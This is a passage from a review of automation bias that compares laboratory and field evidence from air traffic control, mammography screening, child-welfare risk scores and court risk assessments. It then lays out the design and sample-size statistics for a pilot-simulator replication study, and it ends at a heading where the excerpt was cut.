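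*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, is less reassuring. It covers control towers and approach control as well as en route centres. Most alerts received no response, often because the situation had already resolved or the controller had dealt with it. When controllers did act, they usually did so before the alert, as in Wickens and colleagues' study. The report still warns that so many useless alerts may desensitise controllers.

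Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings in en route control were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. If a controller wrongly ignored a real conflict that then resolved itself by luck, the alert could be counted as a nuisance. This measure helps in deciding whether an alert is useful to controllers, but it can't show whether they are right to ignore it. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by judging alerts from the aircraft's tracks.

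In some places, true alerts are too rare for any test of this kind. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of West Africa, of which 313 were false. A controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time, but would still be wrong to stop checking the radar, because checking takes little effort and a collision could kill hundreds of people. Two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers have stopped checking.

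Some controllers acted before the alert, whereas the W/PANES students often missed events that their aid did not announce. Controllers have a reason to look for conflicts, because separating aircraft is their main task, and they can do so easily, because the information they need is on the screen in front of them. But Wickens and colleagues started from alerts that had sounded, so their sample can't show how many conflicts the controllers would have missed when the system failed to announce them.

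## Evidence from medicine, courts and child welfare

Missed detections are easier to identify in breast screening than in air traffic control, where nobody keeps a list of the conflicts that an alerting system missed. Clinics can store what the software marked on each mammogram, and a biopsy or a later examination usually reveals whether the woman had cancer. Researchers can then check whether radiologists found the cancers that the software missed. Child welfare agencies and courts also keep the scores their staff saw, although it is harder to establish whether those scores were right. Professionals in all three fields make thousands of decisions with these aids, whereas a pilot may never encounter a false engine fire warning.

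Medicine, court work and child welfare differ too much from flying for their error rates to apply to pilots. But studies of these fields can show whether laboratory findings on how people respond to wrong automated advice have held up at work.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer. The reader, a radiologist or other trained specialist, is supposed to examine the film first, then look at the marks and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A reader who misses a cancer because the software did not mark it makes an omission error.

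In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British mammogram readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer. They chose cancers that the software had handled badly. It had marked ten correctly, put marks only in the wrong places on 11, and left nine unmarked. The readers missed so many cancers that Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without the software. Readers without the software recalled patients with unmarked cancers in 46 per cent of decisions, compared with 21 per cent for readers who had it.

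Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the films. When Alberdi and colleagues left out six that experienced readers considered undetectable, the figures for unmarked cancers were 54 and 33 per cent, so a large gap remained.

The bigger problem is that the readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The table shows how often each group recalled each kind of case. The last column, calculated from these percentages, is the odds of a recall with the software divided by the odds without it. For the unmarked cancers, that is (21/79) / (46/54), or 0.31.

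| Kind of case | Recalled with software | Recalled without software | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | 0.58 |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% | 0.31 |
| Cancer, unmarked, without the probably invisible ones | 33% | 54% | 0.42 |
| No cancer, marked | 8% | 13% | 0.58 |
| No cancer, unmarked | 6% | 12% | 0.47 |

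Readers with the software recalled fewer cases of every kind, even the cancers it had marked correctly. If they had just followed the marks, they should have found more of those. When the cancers that were probably invisible are left out, their odds of recalling a case were roughly half those of readers without the software in every row, so the unmarked cancers no longer stand out. Several of the differences could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that readers with the software were stricter about recalling anyone.

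The readers may have been stricter to begin with, or the software may have made them stricter. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a later overview, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues suggest how the software could have this effect. Readers who know that marks are coming may pass over an ambiguous feature at first, expecting the software to catch it if it matters. That would be a harmful effect of the aid, but the 25-point gap would then overstate how much readers relied on the absence of a mark on a particular film.

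The readers also seem to have misjudged the software. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, about twice the share it missed in an earlier trial that all 20 readers had taken part in. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial.

### The same readers with and without marks

That earlier trial was better designed to answer this question. Fifty readers examined 180 cases twice, once with the software and once without, in random order. On average, the software did not significantly change how many women with cancer or how many healthy women they recalled.

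Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious feature. They concentrated on the 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had failed to recall. These contained 82 cancerous features, of which the software had marked 48 correctly. With the software, readers marked those 48 features 1.6 percentage points more often, and the other 34 features 4.7 points less often. Weighted by the number of features, the two effects nearly cancel out:

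(48 × 1.6 − 34 × 4.7) / 82 ≈ −1.0 percentage point

This matches the overall change that Alberdi and colleagues report, which was not statistically significant. The software did influence the readers, but in opposite directions depending on whether its output was correct.

The fall of 4.7 points is much smaller than the 25-point difference in the 2004 comparison, and more credible because each reader was compared with themselves. One figure counts marks on features and the other counts recalls of patients, so they measure slightly different things. Both come from tests with prepared sets of films, so even the smaller figure, which comes from a clinical trial, isn't a field result.

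The forms also showed that readers sometimes made the correct decision for the wrong reason. In about 13.5 per cent of recalls of women with cancer, the reader had marked another feature as suspicious instead of the cancer. The proportion was the same with and without the software. A hospital database that stores only the recall would count these cancers as spotted by the reader, and so could overstate how well readers catch cancers the software misses.

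Some readers used the marks to interpret features they had already seen. Hartswood and colleagues, quoted in Alberdi and colleagues' overview, recorded one reader saying "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Others treated the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall the patient. These readers had looked at the film, so the failure-to-check account doesn't fit them well. Unlike Skitka's participants, who had gauges that were always accurate, they were weighing an ambiguous image together with the software's output, which is sensible if the output carries information.

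Experience did not clearly protect readers. A further reanalysis of the trial, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013), found that the software helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones. When the software misses a subtle cancer, it does not worsen the decision of a reader who would have missed that cancer anyway.

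### From the test set to the clinic

Fenton and colleagues (2007) carried out the largest field study of this older software that Alberdi and colleagues describe, covering more than 200,000 women at 43 American screening centres over four years. Cancer detection hardly changed with the software, but recalls and biopsies increased. In the 2004 laboratory comparison, readers had recalled 10 per cent of healthy women with the software and 14 per cent without it, although that difference could have been due to chance. The laboratory result therefore did not predict even the direction of the effect on false alarms. The two studies also differed in country and readers, and American radiologists may have had more reason to fear missing a cancer that the software had marked. Fenton and colleagues' results do not separate marked from unmarked cancers, so they do not show whether the omission errors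 seen in the laboratory also occurred in practice.

One reason to expect different behaviour in the clinic is that cancer is rare there. *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) gives a figure of about seven cancers per 1,000 women screened. If the software left no marks on 10 per cent of cancer cases and 30 per cent of healthy women's films, then 1,000 women would include 0.7 unmarked cancers and about 298 unmarked healthy cases, so roughly one unmarked film in 430 would show cancer. In the 2004 test set, nine of the 27 unmarked films did, or one in three. A radiologist who has learned at work that an unmarked film is almost always normal will do badly in such a test, but may not have relied too much on the software in the clinic.

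Radiologists may also read differently in the laboratory than in the clinic, whether or not they have an aid. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read a set of mammograms in the laboratory that included films they had already read in the clinic. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from each other. Error rates measured in the laboratory may therefore be higher, and vary more between radiologists, than those in ordinary practice.

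Soh and colleagues note that Gur's readers had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which complicates the comparison. In their own study, ten readers each reread about 200 examinations from their past work under conditions much closer to the originals. When readers could see the woman's earlier mammograms, their test readings agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Readers who took an identical test twice agreed with themselves at 0.77, so the move from clinic to test added little inconsistency.

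Soh's readers, unlike Gur's, tended to find more cancers in the test than in the clinic, though the difference was not significant. The choice of films could explain this. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had found at work and ten they had missed, which would fix clinical sensitivity (the share of cancers found) at 50 per cent. Other readers had found all of the missed cancers, so they were visible, and a second look would probably catch some of them, whether in the clinic or in a test.

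Neither study tested how the setting changes the response to wrong advice. If people read worse in the laboratory both with and without an aid, the measured difference between the two conditions could still be accurate. The test set would then have what simulator research calls relative validity, but not absolute validity.

### Wrong suggestions and a successful trial

Newer AI systems can suggest a diagnosis as well as mark areas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The experimenters made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were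 wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists usually gave the wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong. But the comparison is between wrong and right suggestions, not between wrong suggestions and none. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 per cent of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by 20. Choosing the wrong category also does not always mean missing a cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to similar treatment.

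A large trial of AI in actual screening had a much more encouraging result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on nearly 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to standard screening by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them detect suspicious areas. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

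It would be a mistake to conclude that Swedish radiologists caught the AI's errors. Let m be the share of cancers that the AI flags, and let F and U be the shares of flagged and unflagged cancers that radiologists find. Overall sensitivity is then

m × F + (1 − m) × U

Suppose the AI flags 90 per cent of cancers. Without its help, radiologists might find 76 per cent of those cancers and 54 per cent of the rest, or 73.8 per cent overall. With its help, they might find 85.8 per cent of the flagged cancers and only 33 per cent of the rest, or 80.5 per cent overall. Only the two totals come from the trial, but the example shows that its result is compatible with a severe increase in omission errors, though it is equally compatible with no increase. To find out whether omission errors increased, researchers could run the AI afterwards on the control group's images and compare how often each group's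 radiologists found the cancers that it rated as low risk.

Even that comparison would mix the effect of trusting the AI too much with the effect of using fewer radiologists. An examination that the AI rates as low risk may get one radiologist instead of two, and one radiologist will miss more cancers than two even if nobody trusts the AI too much. The equivalent in a cockpit would be removing the second pilot whenever the computer found nothing wrong.

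Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a more direct sign of what screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each group had about 53,000 women, so that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. Combined with the sensitivities, these numbers imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from finding some 80 more cancers at screening, rather than from the 11 or so fewer interval cancers. The trial is good evidence that this way of screening works at least as well as the standard one, which is what a hospital choosing between them needs to know. But the net result doesn't separate out errors caused by automation bias.

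### Language models in the clinic

A doctor might find a language model's fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis harder to dismiss than a mark on an X-ray film. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

In the simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents (doctors training as specialists) assessed breast images with advice from a language model, some of it deliberately wrong. The study counted a response as automation bias if the resident's rating or treatment recommendation matched the wrong advice. The count includes residents who would have made the same mistake without the advice, so it overstates the effect of the advice unless unaided errors are subtracted. The first AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues had an unaided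 group for this purpose.

A simulation also can't show how often clinicians accept wrong advice during a working day. To measure that, researchers would need to know the model's advice, the doctor's opinion before seeing it and the patient's actual condition. Screening programmes routinely collect data on the patient's actual condition, but many ordinary consultations end without anyone establishing the correct diagnosis.

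### A software fault at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave wrong risk scores to staff who decide whether to investigate child abuse, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the records to study how the staff responded.

Call workers at the county's hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report for investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be placed outside the home or reported again. If the predicted risk of placement was in the top range, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. But some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes calculated scores from incomplete information.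 De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

The workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. After its introduction, the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 per cent, but the rate among cases that deserved the mandatory label according to the corrected scores rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Workers screened in 66 per cent of all cases with a mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those that had received the label by mistake.

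Workers were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in nearly 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. When investigators visited, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15 per cent of the others. When scores were too high, workers clearly resisted them only in the top range.

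This is close to an ideal test of how people respond to wrong advice. The staff were professionals making real decisions, they did not know the tool was faulty, and the wrong scores appeared among correct ones during normal work. There is also a standard for what the tool should have displayed. None of the aviation field data has all of these features.

One limitation is that the fault removed information about a family's history, so it mattered most for families with a lot of history. Workers could still open the original records and plainly see the missing facts, which may have made the underestimated cases unusually easy to recognise. An error in a case with little on file would be much harder to catch.

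De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged whether a score was wrong by comparing it with the tool's own corrected prediction, not with the child's actual situation. A worker who screened in a wrongly labelled case may have had a good reason, such as an alarming phone call. The 57 per cent is therefore not a rate of commission errors. To estimate one, researchers would need to know how many of those cases workers would have screened in without the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reconstruct the faulty scores for the period before the tool was introduced, so they had no matching earlier cases for comparison.

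Comparing workers' decisions on correct and wrong scores cannot fill this gap. If workers based 80 per cent of their decision on the score and 20 per cent on what they hear and read, they would still screen in more of the underestimated cases than of other cases with the same displayed score, because the other information would be more worrying. The difference therefore rules out blind obedience to the score, but not excessive reliance on it.

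De-Arteaga and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point, finding that workers screened in about the same share of cases that deserved the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The displayed score apparently had no influence on these cases. That is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58 to 71 per cent, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. Perhaps the tool's introduction led workers to pay more attention to family history in general, or perhaps too few cases had very low scores to reveal a difference.

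If workers also screened in about 71 per cent of the correctly labelled cases, the overall figure of 66 per cent implies that roughly a third of the mandatory labels were wrong. Many of the wrong labels probably came from scores just over the threshold. Still, the tool's most urgent label was often wrong, and the desktop simulations showed that people check such an aid more than one that almost never fails. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues list this experience and the access to original records as likely reasons for the good result, and they doubt that the same can be assumed for workers hired later.

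### Risk scores in court

In many American courts, judges see a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether the judge received the score from one risk assessment tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

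This randomised experiment took place in a real court, but it varied whether the judge had a score, not whether the score was right. An average effect near zero could mean that the judge ignored the score, that it usually matched what the judge already thought, or that it made some decisions harsher and others more lenient. The reanalysed mammography trial is a reason not to assume that the judge ignored the score.

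It is also unclear what would count as a wrong score. If a defendant given a 10 per cent risk of reoffending does reoffend, that does not prove the score wrong. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone. It notes that a defendant may remain in jail after the judge has allowed release, for instance because of an earlier case or because immigration authorities want to begin deportation. Jail records therefore do not always show whether the judge followed the score.

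De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study that comes closer to testing wrong advice in court. People had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences for violent offences. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient but discount those that were too harsh. Workers at the hotline were best at resisting scores that were too low. Professionals in both settings resisted wrong advice selectively, and which errors they caught seems to have depended on the job, a difference that an overall rate of resistance would not show. Because people made the Maryland mistakes, the study is evidence of how judges treat official advice in general, not automated advice in particular.

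### Survey experiments with officials

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments to test for automation bias, which here meant following an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The participants were ordinary citizens in the first two experiments and 1,345 civil servants in the Netherlands in the third. None of the experiments showed automation bias.

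Officials who accept every wrong prediction from both sources show no automation bias by this definition. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine makes the same mistake whether a computer or a colleague raised the alarm, so the definition is too narrow for most safety purposes. But it does isolate what is special about automation, as Skitka's comparison of computers and gauges was meant to do.

The surveys and the Wisconsin court experiment both found little effect, but this is no evidence that survey results transfer to courts, because the two measured different effects. The surveys compared advice from algorithms with advice from experts, whereas the experiment compared advice with no advice. Judges could treat algorithms and experts exactly alike and still change many decisions when they receive a score.

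In the second survey, citizens were more likely to follow a negative prediction, whatever its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They answered shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made them more careful. Field results are also mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence from Kentucky that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, but found no such disparity in how hotline staff treated mandatory cases.

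*‘Just like I thought’* reports that prior beliefs also mattered in an experiment where Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Relying on intuition would protect them against wrong recommendations that seem odd, but not against ones that fit their expectations.

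| Question | Laboratory or survey result | Field result | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do readers miss cancers that software leaves unmarked? | Alberdi and colleagues: recalls fell from 46% to 21% between separate groups; Alberdi and colleagues: marking fell 4.7 points in the same readers | Fenton and colleagues: overall detection hardly changed | Field result not separated by mark |
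| Does the software change recalls of healthy women? | Alberdi and colleagues: 10% with it, 14% without, possibly chance | Fenton and colleagues: recalls increased | Opposite directions, but different countries and readers |
| Do radiologists perform alike in tests and in the clinic? | Gur and colleagues: worse in the laboratory; Soh and colleagues: similar or slightly better | The same radiologists' earlier clinical readings | Extra aid in Gur's clinic; selected films in Soh's tests |
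| Do radiologists follow wrong AI suggestions? | Dratsch and colleagues: 20–46% of ratings correct after a wrong suggestion | Gommers and colleagues: sensitivity 80.5% with AI, 73.8% without | Field result combines right and wrong AI output |
| Do people follow wrong instructions or scores? | Skitka's students: followed 65% of wrong instructions | De-Arteaga and colleagues: 57% of wrongly labelled cases screened in | Different tasks; the 57% is not an error rate |
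| Do officials defer to algorithms? | Alon-Barkat and Busuioc: no more than to human experts | Imai and colleagues: little overall effect of a risk score | Different comparison groups |

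## How a replication test could be designed

The laboratory and field studies of mammography differed in country, readers and films as well as in setting, so nobody can tell which of these differences changed the results. Skitka's written scenario and the bird strike simulation are just as hard to compare. A better test of whether findings transfer between settings would keep the people and the event the same and change only the setting. Such a test is technically feasible, but it needs far more airline crews than past experiments have had.

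### One event in four settings

The false fire warning from 1998 would be a poor test event because every pilot obeyed it. If everyone makes an error in one condition, no other condition can produce more errors, and researchers can't find out what causes them.

A less urgent problem leaves more room for differences. For example, a crew in cruise flight could hear a thump. In one version, the aid wrongly reports damage to the right engine and recommends shutting it down, although the engine's oil pressure, temperature and vibration are normal. In the other, the aid wrongly reports that both engines are normal and recommends continuing, although the right engine's oil pressure is falling and it is vibrating strongly. Researchers could first run a small trial to check that crews follow the aid's wrong advice often enough, but not always.

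The recommendation to continue has to be an explicit message. If the aid were silent, a crew that missed the falling oil pressure would make an omission error, and the two versions would no longer test the same thing. The messages should also be equally forceful, unlike those in Skitka's car and reactor scenarios.

Besides the aid's recommendation, researchers would vary whether the contradicting readings are in plain view or the crew has to look them up.

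| Setting | Readings in plain view | Crew has to look them up | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Next to the aid's message | On a page the crew can choose to open | None |
| Desktop task | Always on the screen | Visible for a few seconds after a key press | Tracking a target with a joystick |
| Part-task simulator | On the main engine display | On a secondary display page | Flying and checklists |
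| Full-mission simulation | On the main engine display | On a secondary display page | A complete flight with radio traffic and cabin crew |

Everything else should stay the same, including the choice to shut the engine down, reduce it to idle or leave it alone. Two pilots should decide together in every setting, even on paper, because otherwise the number of people would change along with the equipment. No crew should receive reliability percentages, since pilots don't get them at work.

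Researchers would draw the crews at random from one pool, such as an airline's crews for one type of aircraft, and randomly assign each crew to one setting and one version. This makes it unlikely that one group will contain far more experts than another, as happened in the 2004 mammography study. Testing students in the two cheaper settings would also be useful, because the original findings came from students. If only pilots were tested, researchers couldn't tell whether a different result was due to the setting or to the people.

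### What each explanation predicts

The error rates below are invented. Each row shows roughly what researchers should find if only that explanation were true.

| Explanation | Aid recommends shutdown, readings in view | Aid recommends shutdown, crew must look | Aid recommends continuing, readings in view | Aid recommends continuing, crew must look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to check | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
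| Discounting | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Action bias | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The row for action bias assumes that crews do look up the readings, because nobody can prefer a source they haven't seen.

The failure-to-check account would gain strong support if crews made many errors when they had to look up the readings but few when the readings were in view. It would be hard to defend if errors were about equally common in both conditions and crews who followed the aid could correctly report the readings that contradicted it. A result between these two is more likely. If errors fell from 50 to 30 per cent when the readings were in view, failure to check would explain some of the errors but leave many unexplained.

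A preference for action and a preference for the aid can be calculated separately. Let a be the percentage of crews that shut down the engine when the aid recommends it, and b the percentage that do so when the readings call for it. Then

preference for action = (a + b)/2 − 50

preference for the aid = (a − b)/2

In Skitka's reactor scenario, students followed the computer in 68 per cent of choices when only the computer indicated a shutdown, and followed the gauges in 69 per cent when only the gauges did. The students therefore had a preference for action of 18.5 percentage points and a preference for the computer of −0.5 points. If 80 per cent of crews shut down the engine when only the aid recommended it, and 40 per cent did so when only the readings indicated it, their preference for action would be 10 points and their preference for the aid would be 20.

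A preference for action is not necessarily a bias, because shutting down a suspect engine may be the safer choice. To check, researchers could give all the information to other pilots from the same pool and let them decide without time pressure. If these pilots also favoured a shutdown, the crews' preference would look more like caution, although pilots with plenty of time might share the bias. Even if pilots disagreed about the best response, the experiment could still show whether the preference for action replicates, which was Skitka's question.

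### Controls, eye tracking and scoring

Some crews should hear the thump and see the same readings, but have no aid. If 15 per cent of them shut down a healthy engine, compared with 50 per cent of crews who get the wrong message, the message accounts for 35 of those 50 percentage points. Unaided crews can serve as a baseline because the thump gives them a reason to act too.

Eye tracking would show whether the pilots looked at the readings before they acted, and for how long. Comparing crews who looked with crews who didn't could exaggerate the benefit of looking, because careful crews may both look more and make fewer errors for other reasons. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning crews either to have the readings in view or to have to look them up. The eye-tracking data can then help explain any difference between the two groups.

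Researchers could find out whether pilots took in the readings they looked at by questioning them right after the decision, as Manzey and colleagues did. This would work in all four settings.

Researchers also need to agree on what counts as an error. In W/PANES, Skitka counted an omission error only if the student did not respond at all, because even a wrong response showed that the student had noticed something. A researcher who also counted wrong responses could report more errors from the same data. The bird strike crew that restarted its engine is also hard to classify, and in a group of four crews, the classification of one crew can change the result.

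For the engine event, scorers might count a shutdown even if the crew reverses it, treat idle thrust as a separate category, and record a crew that has done nothing after five minutes as having chosen to continue. Two people who don't know which version a crew received should score the recordings independently.

### One clean observation per crew

Skitka could ask each student for 18 choices, but a simulator crew provides only about one clean observation. Once a crew discovers that the aid can be wrong, it is likely to be more careful, as students were after an early failure in the second AutoCAMS experiment. Researchers can still record its response to a second wrong message but should analyse that response separately.

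For the same reason, a crew can't go through all four settings. Changing the order of events doesn't solve the problem either. Skitka used 12 orders of trials in W/PANES, which spread the effects of order evenly across events, but most of the errors came after students had had a chance to notice an earlier one.

The sample size therefore has to be counted in crews. If p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates in two groups and p̄ is their average, the number of crews needed in each group is about

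n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the two-sided 5 per cent level. The formula slightly underestimates the number of participants needed when samples are small, so the last column adds a standard correction.

| True error rates | Crews per group | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 15 | 19 |
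| 50% and 25% | 58 | 66 |
| 30% and 20% | 294 | 313 |

The bird strike simulation had only four crews per checklist, so a difference would have been significant by an exact test only if all four crews with one checklist made the error and none with the other did. Even if the true error rates had been 75 and 25 per cent, the chance of that result would have been 0.75⁸, or 10 per cent. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment had nine pilots per group, although each flew many approaches, and the first AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues had 14 students per group. W/PANES had 40 students per group, enough to detect a very large difference but not one between 50 and 25 per cent.

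Testing both factors in one experiment takes fewer crews than testing each separately. With 29 crews in each of the four versions, researchers can compare the 58 crews that had the readings in view with the 58 that had to look them up. They can then regroup the same 116 crews by the aid's recommendation for the second comparison. Running the experiment in all four settings takes 464 crews, not counting those without an aid.

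Showing that an effect differs between settings takes more crews than detecting it in one setting. Suppose that having to look up the readings raises errors from 25 to 50 per cent in the desktop task but leaves them at 25 per cent in the full-mission simulation. Researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects directly, because an effect that is significant on the desktop could be non-significant in the simulator by chance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 102 crews in each of the four groups, compared with 58 per group for the desktop effect alone.

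### Showing that an effect is absent

One objection to the study of nuclear control rooms was that eight crews were too few to settle the dispute, and the same objection applies to any study that finds no significant difference. To support a claim of no effect, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as 10 percentage points, and then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the 5 per cent level, this means checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points.

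Suppose 25 of 100 crews make the error with the readings in view, and 27 of 100 do so when they have to look. The difference is two points, but the interval runs from about −8 to +12, so researchers could rule out a difference of 15 points but not one of 10. If the true rate were 25 per cent in both groups, they would need 322 crews per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 10-point difference, and 81 for a 20-point difference. A study can therefore need more crews to show that an effect is negligible than to show that it exists.

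A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Imagine that 6 of 20 crews make the error when they have to look up the readings, and that the rate with the readings in view is known to be 25 per cent. If having to look makes no difference, the rate is still 25 per cent. If it doubles the errors, the rate is 50 per cent. The Bayes factor in favour of no difference is

(0.25/0.50)⁶ × (0.75/0.50)¹⁴ ≈ 4.6

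The result is therefore 4.6 times as probable under the hypothesis that looking up the readings makes no difference to errors as under the hypothesis that it doubles them. But if the alternative is a rise to 35 per cent, the Bayes factor is 0.98, and the same data give almost no reason to prefer either hypothesis. So researchers should choose the alternative before they see the data, and report how much the Bayes factor depends on it.

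### Pilots who expect a failure

Pilots usually expect something to go wrong in a simulator. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested how much this expectation matters in *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*. Twenty airline pilots recovered from an aerodynamic stall both when they expected it and when they did not. Although all of them had practised beforehand in predictable scenarios, they had significantly more difficulty following parts of a recommended recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

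This suggests that pilots can perform better in simulator sessions than they would in flight, at least at recovering from a stall. Commission errors could become rarer if pilots suspect a false message, or more common if they expect a real failure.

Researchers can measure how expectations affect errors by telling a randomly chosen group of crews beforehand that the aid might be wrong. If 20 per cent of these crews made the error, compared with 50 per cent of the others, expectations would matter, and crews in normal service might make the error even more often than the uninformed group. If the rates were similar, the artificial setting would be less of a concern.

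It would also help to include sessions in which nothing fails, so that crews can't be sure a failure is coming, and to ask crews afterwards what they suspected. Crews are likely to tell colleagues about an unusual event, so an experiment that runs for months should use several equivalent events and check whether errors become rarer over time.

An unannounced problem need not seem out of place in training. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) was motivated by new safety regulations that recommended introducing surprise into training for loss of control. Deceiving crews about the purpose of the session is a harder ethical issue. Crews should be able to refuse in advance to take part in research and should get a full explanation afterwards.

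### Using recurrent airline training

Airlines bring pilots back to the simulator for recurrent training, which gives researchers access to more crews than they could afford to recruit. In *Examining flight time, cognitive reflection, workload, stress and metacognition on decision making*, Mohan, Simonovic and colleagues (2024) tested 104 pilots from a large international airline this way in a full-motion simulator. Examiners invited crews who attended training between March and May 2021.

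The crews dealt with a loss of instruments and an engine failure at Bogotá, a difficult airport because of its altitude, mountains and winds. They had to decide whether to continue to Miami, divert or return. Examiners graded their decisions on the airline's five-point scale. They knew the general purpose of the study but not its hypotheses. Participation was voluntary and did not affect the pilots' training results.

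The study shows that researchers can put standardised emergencies into normal training and collect a fairly large sample in three months, but it provides no evidence about automation bias because it did not test a decision aid. At about 50 crews every three months, researchers could test 116 crews in seven months. Comparing error rates of 30 and 20 per cent would require 588 crews, which would take nearly three years unless several airlines took part.

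The number of pilots also overstates the amount of independent information. Mohan and colleagues analysed 104 pilots, but the pilots flew in pairs, and two people in one cockpit share many of their decisions. If the results of crew members have a correlation of ρ, then 104 pilots are worth about

104 / (1 + ρ)

independent pilots. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the effective sample to 69. For an engine shutdown, which is a joint decision, ρ is 1 and the effective sample is 52.

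Mohan and colleagues also report that flight time, three aspects of workload and cognitive reflection (the ability to override a quick but wrong intuition) together explained 56 per cent of the variation in decision grades. This figure appears to be the sum of 6, 23 and 27 per cent from three successive models. Each model included the predictors from the one before, so the final model explained about 27 per cent. A researcher who used the 56 per cent figure to plan a new study would expect these factors to predict differences between pilots much better than they do.

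A test in recurrent training is better at showing what causes commission errors than at predicting how often crews make them in service. Crews from one airline share its procedures and training, and pilots who know that an examiner is watching may check more than usual. Both factors affect the absolute error rate more than they affect the differences between randomly assigned groups.

### Errors that occur anyway

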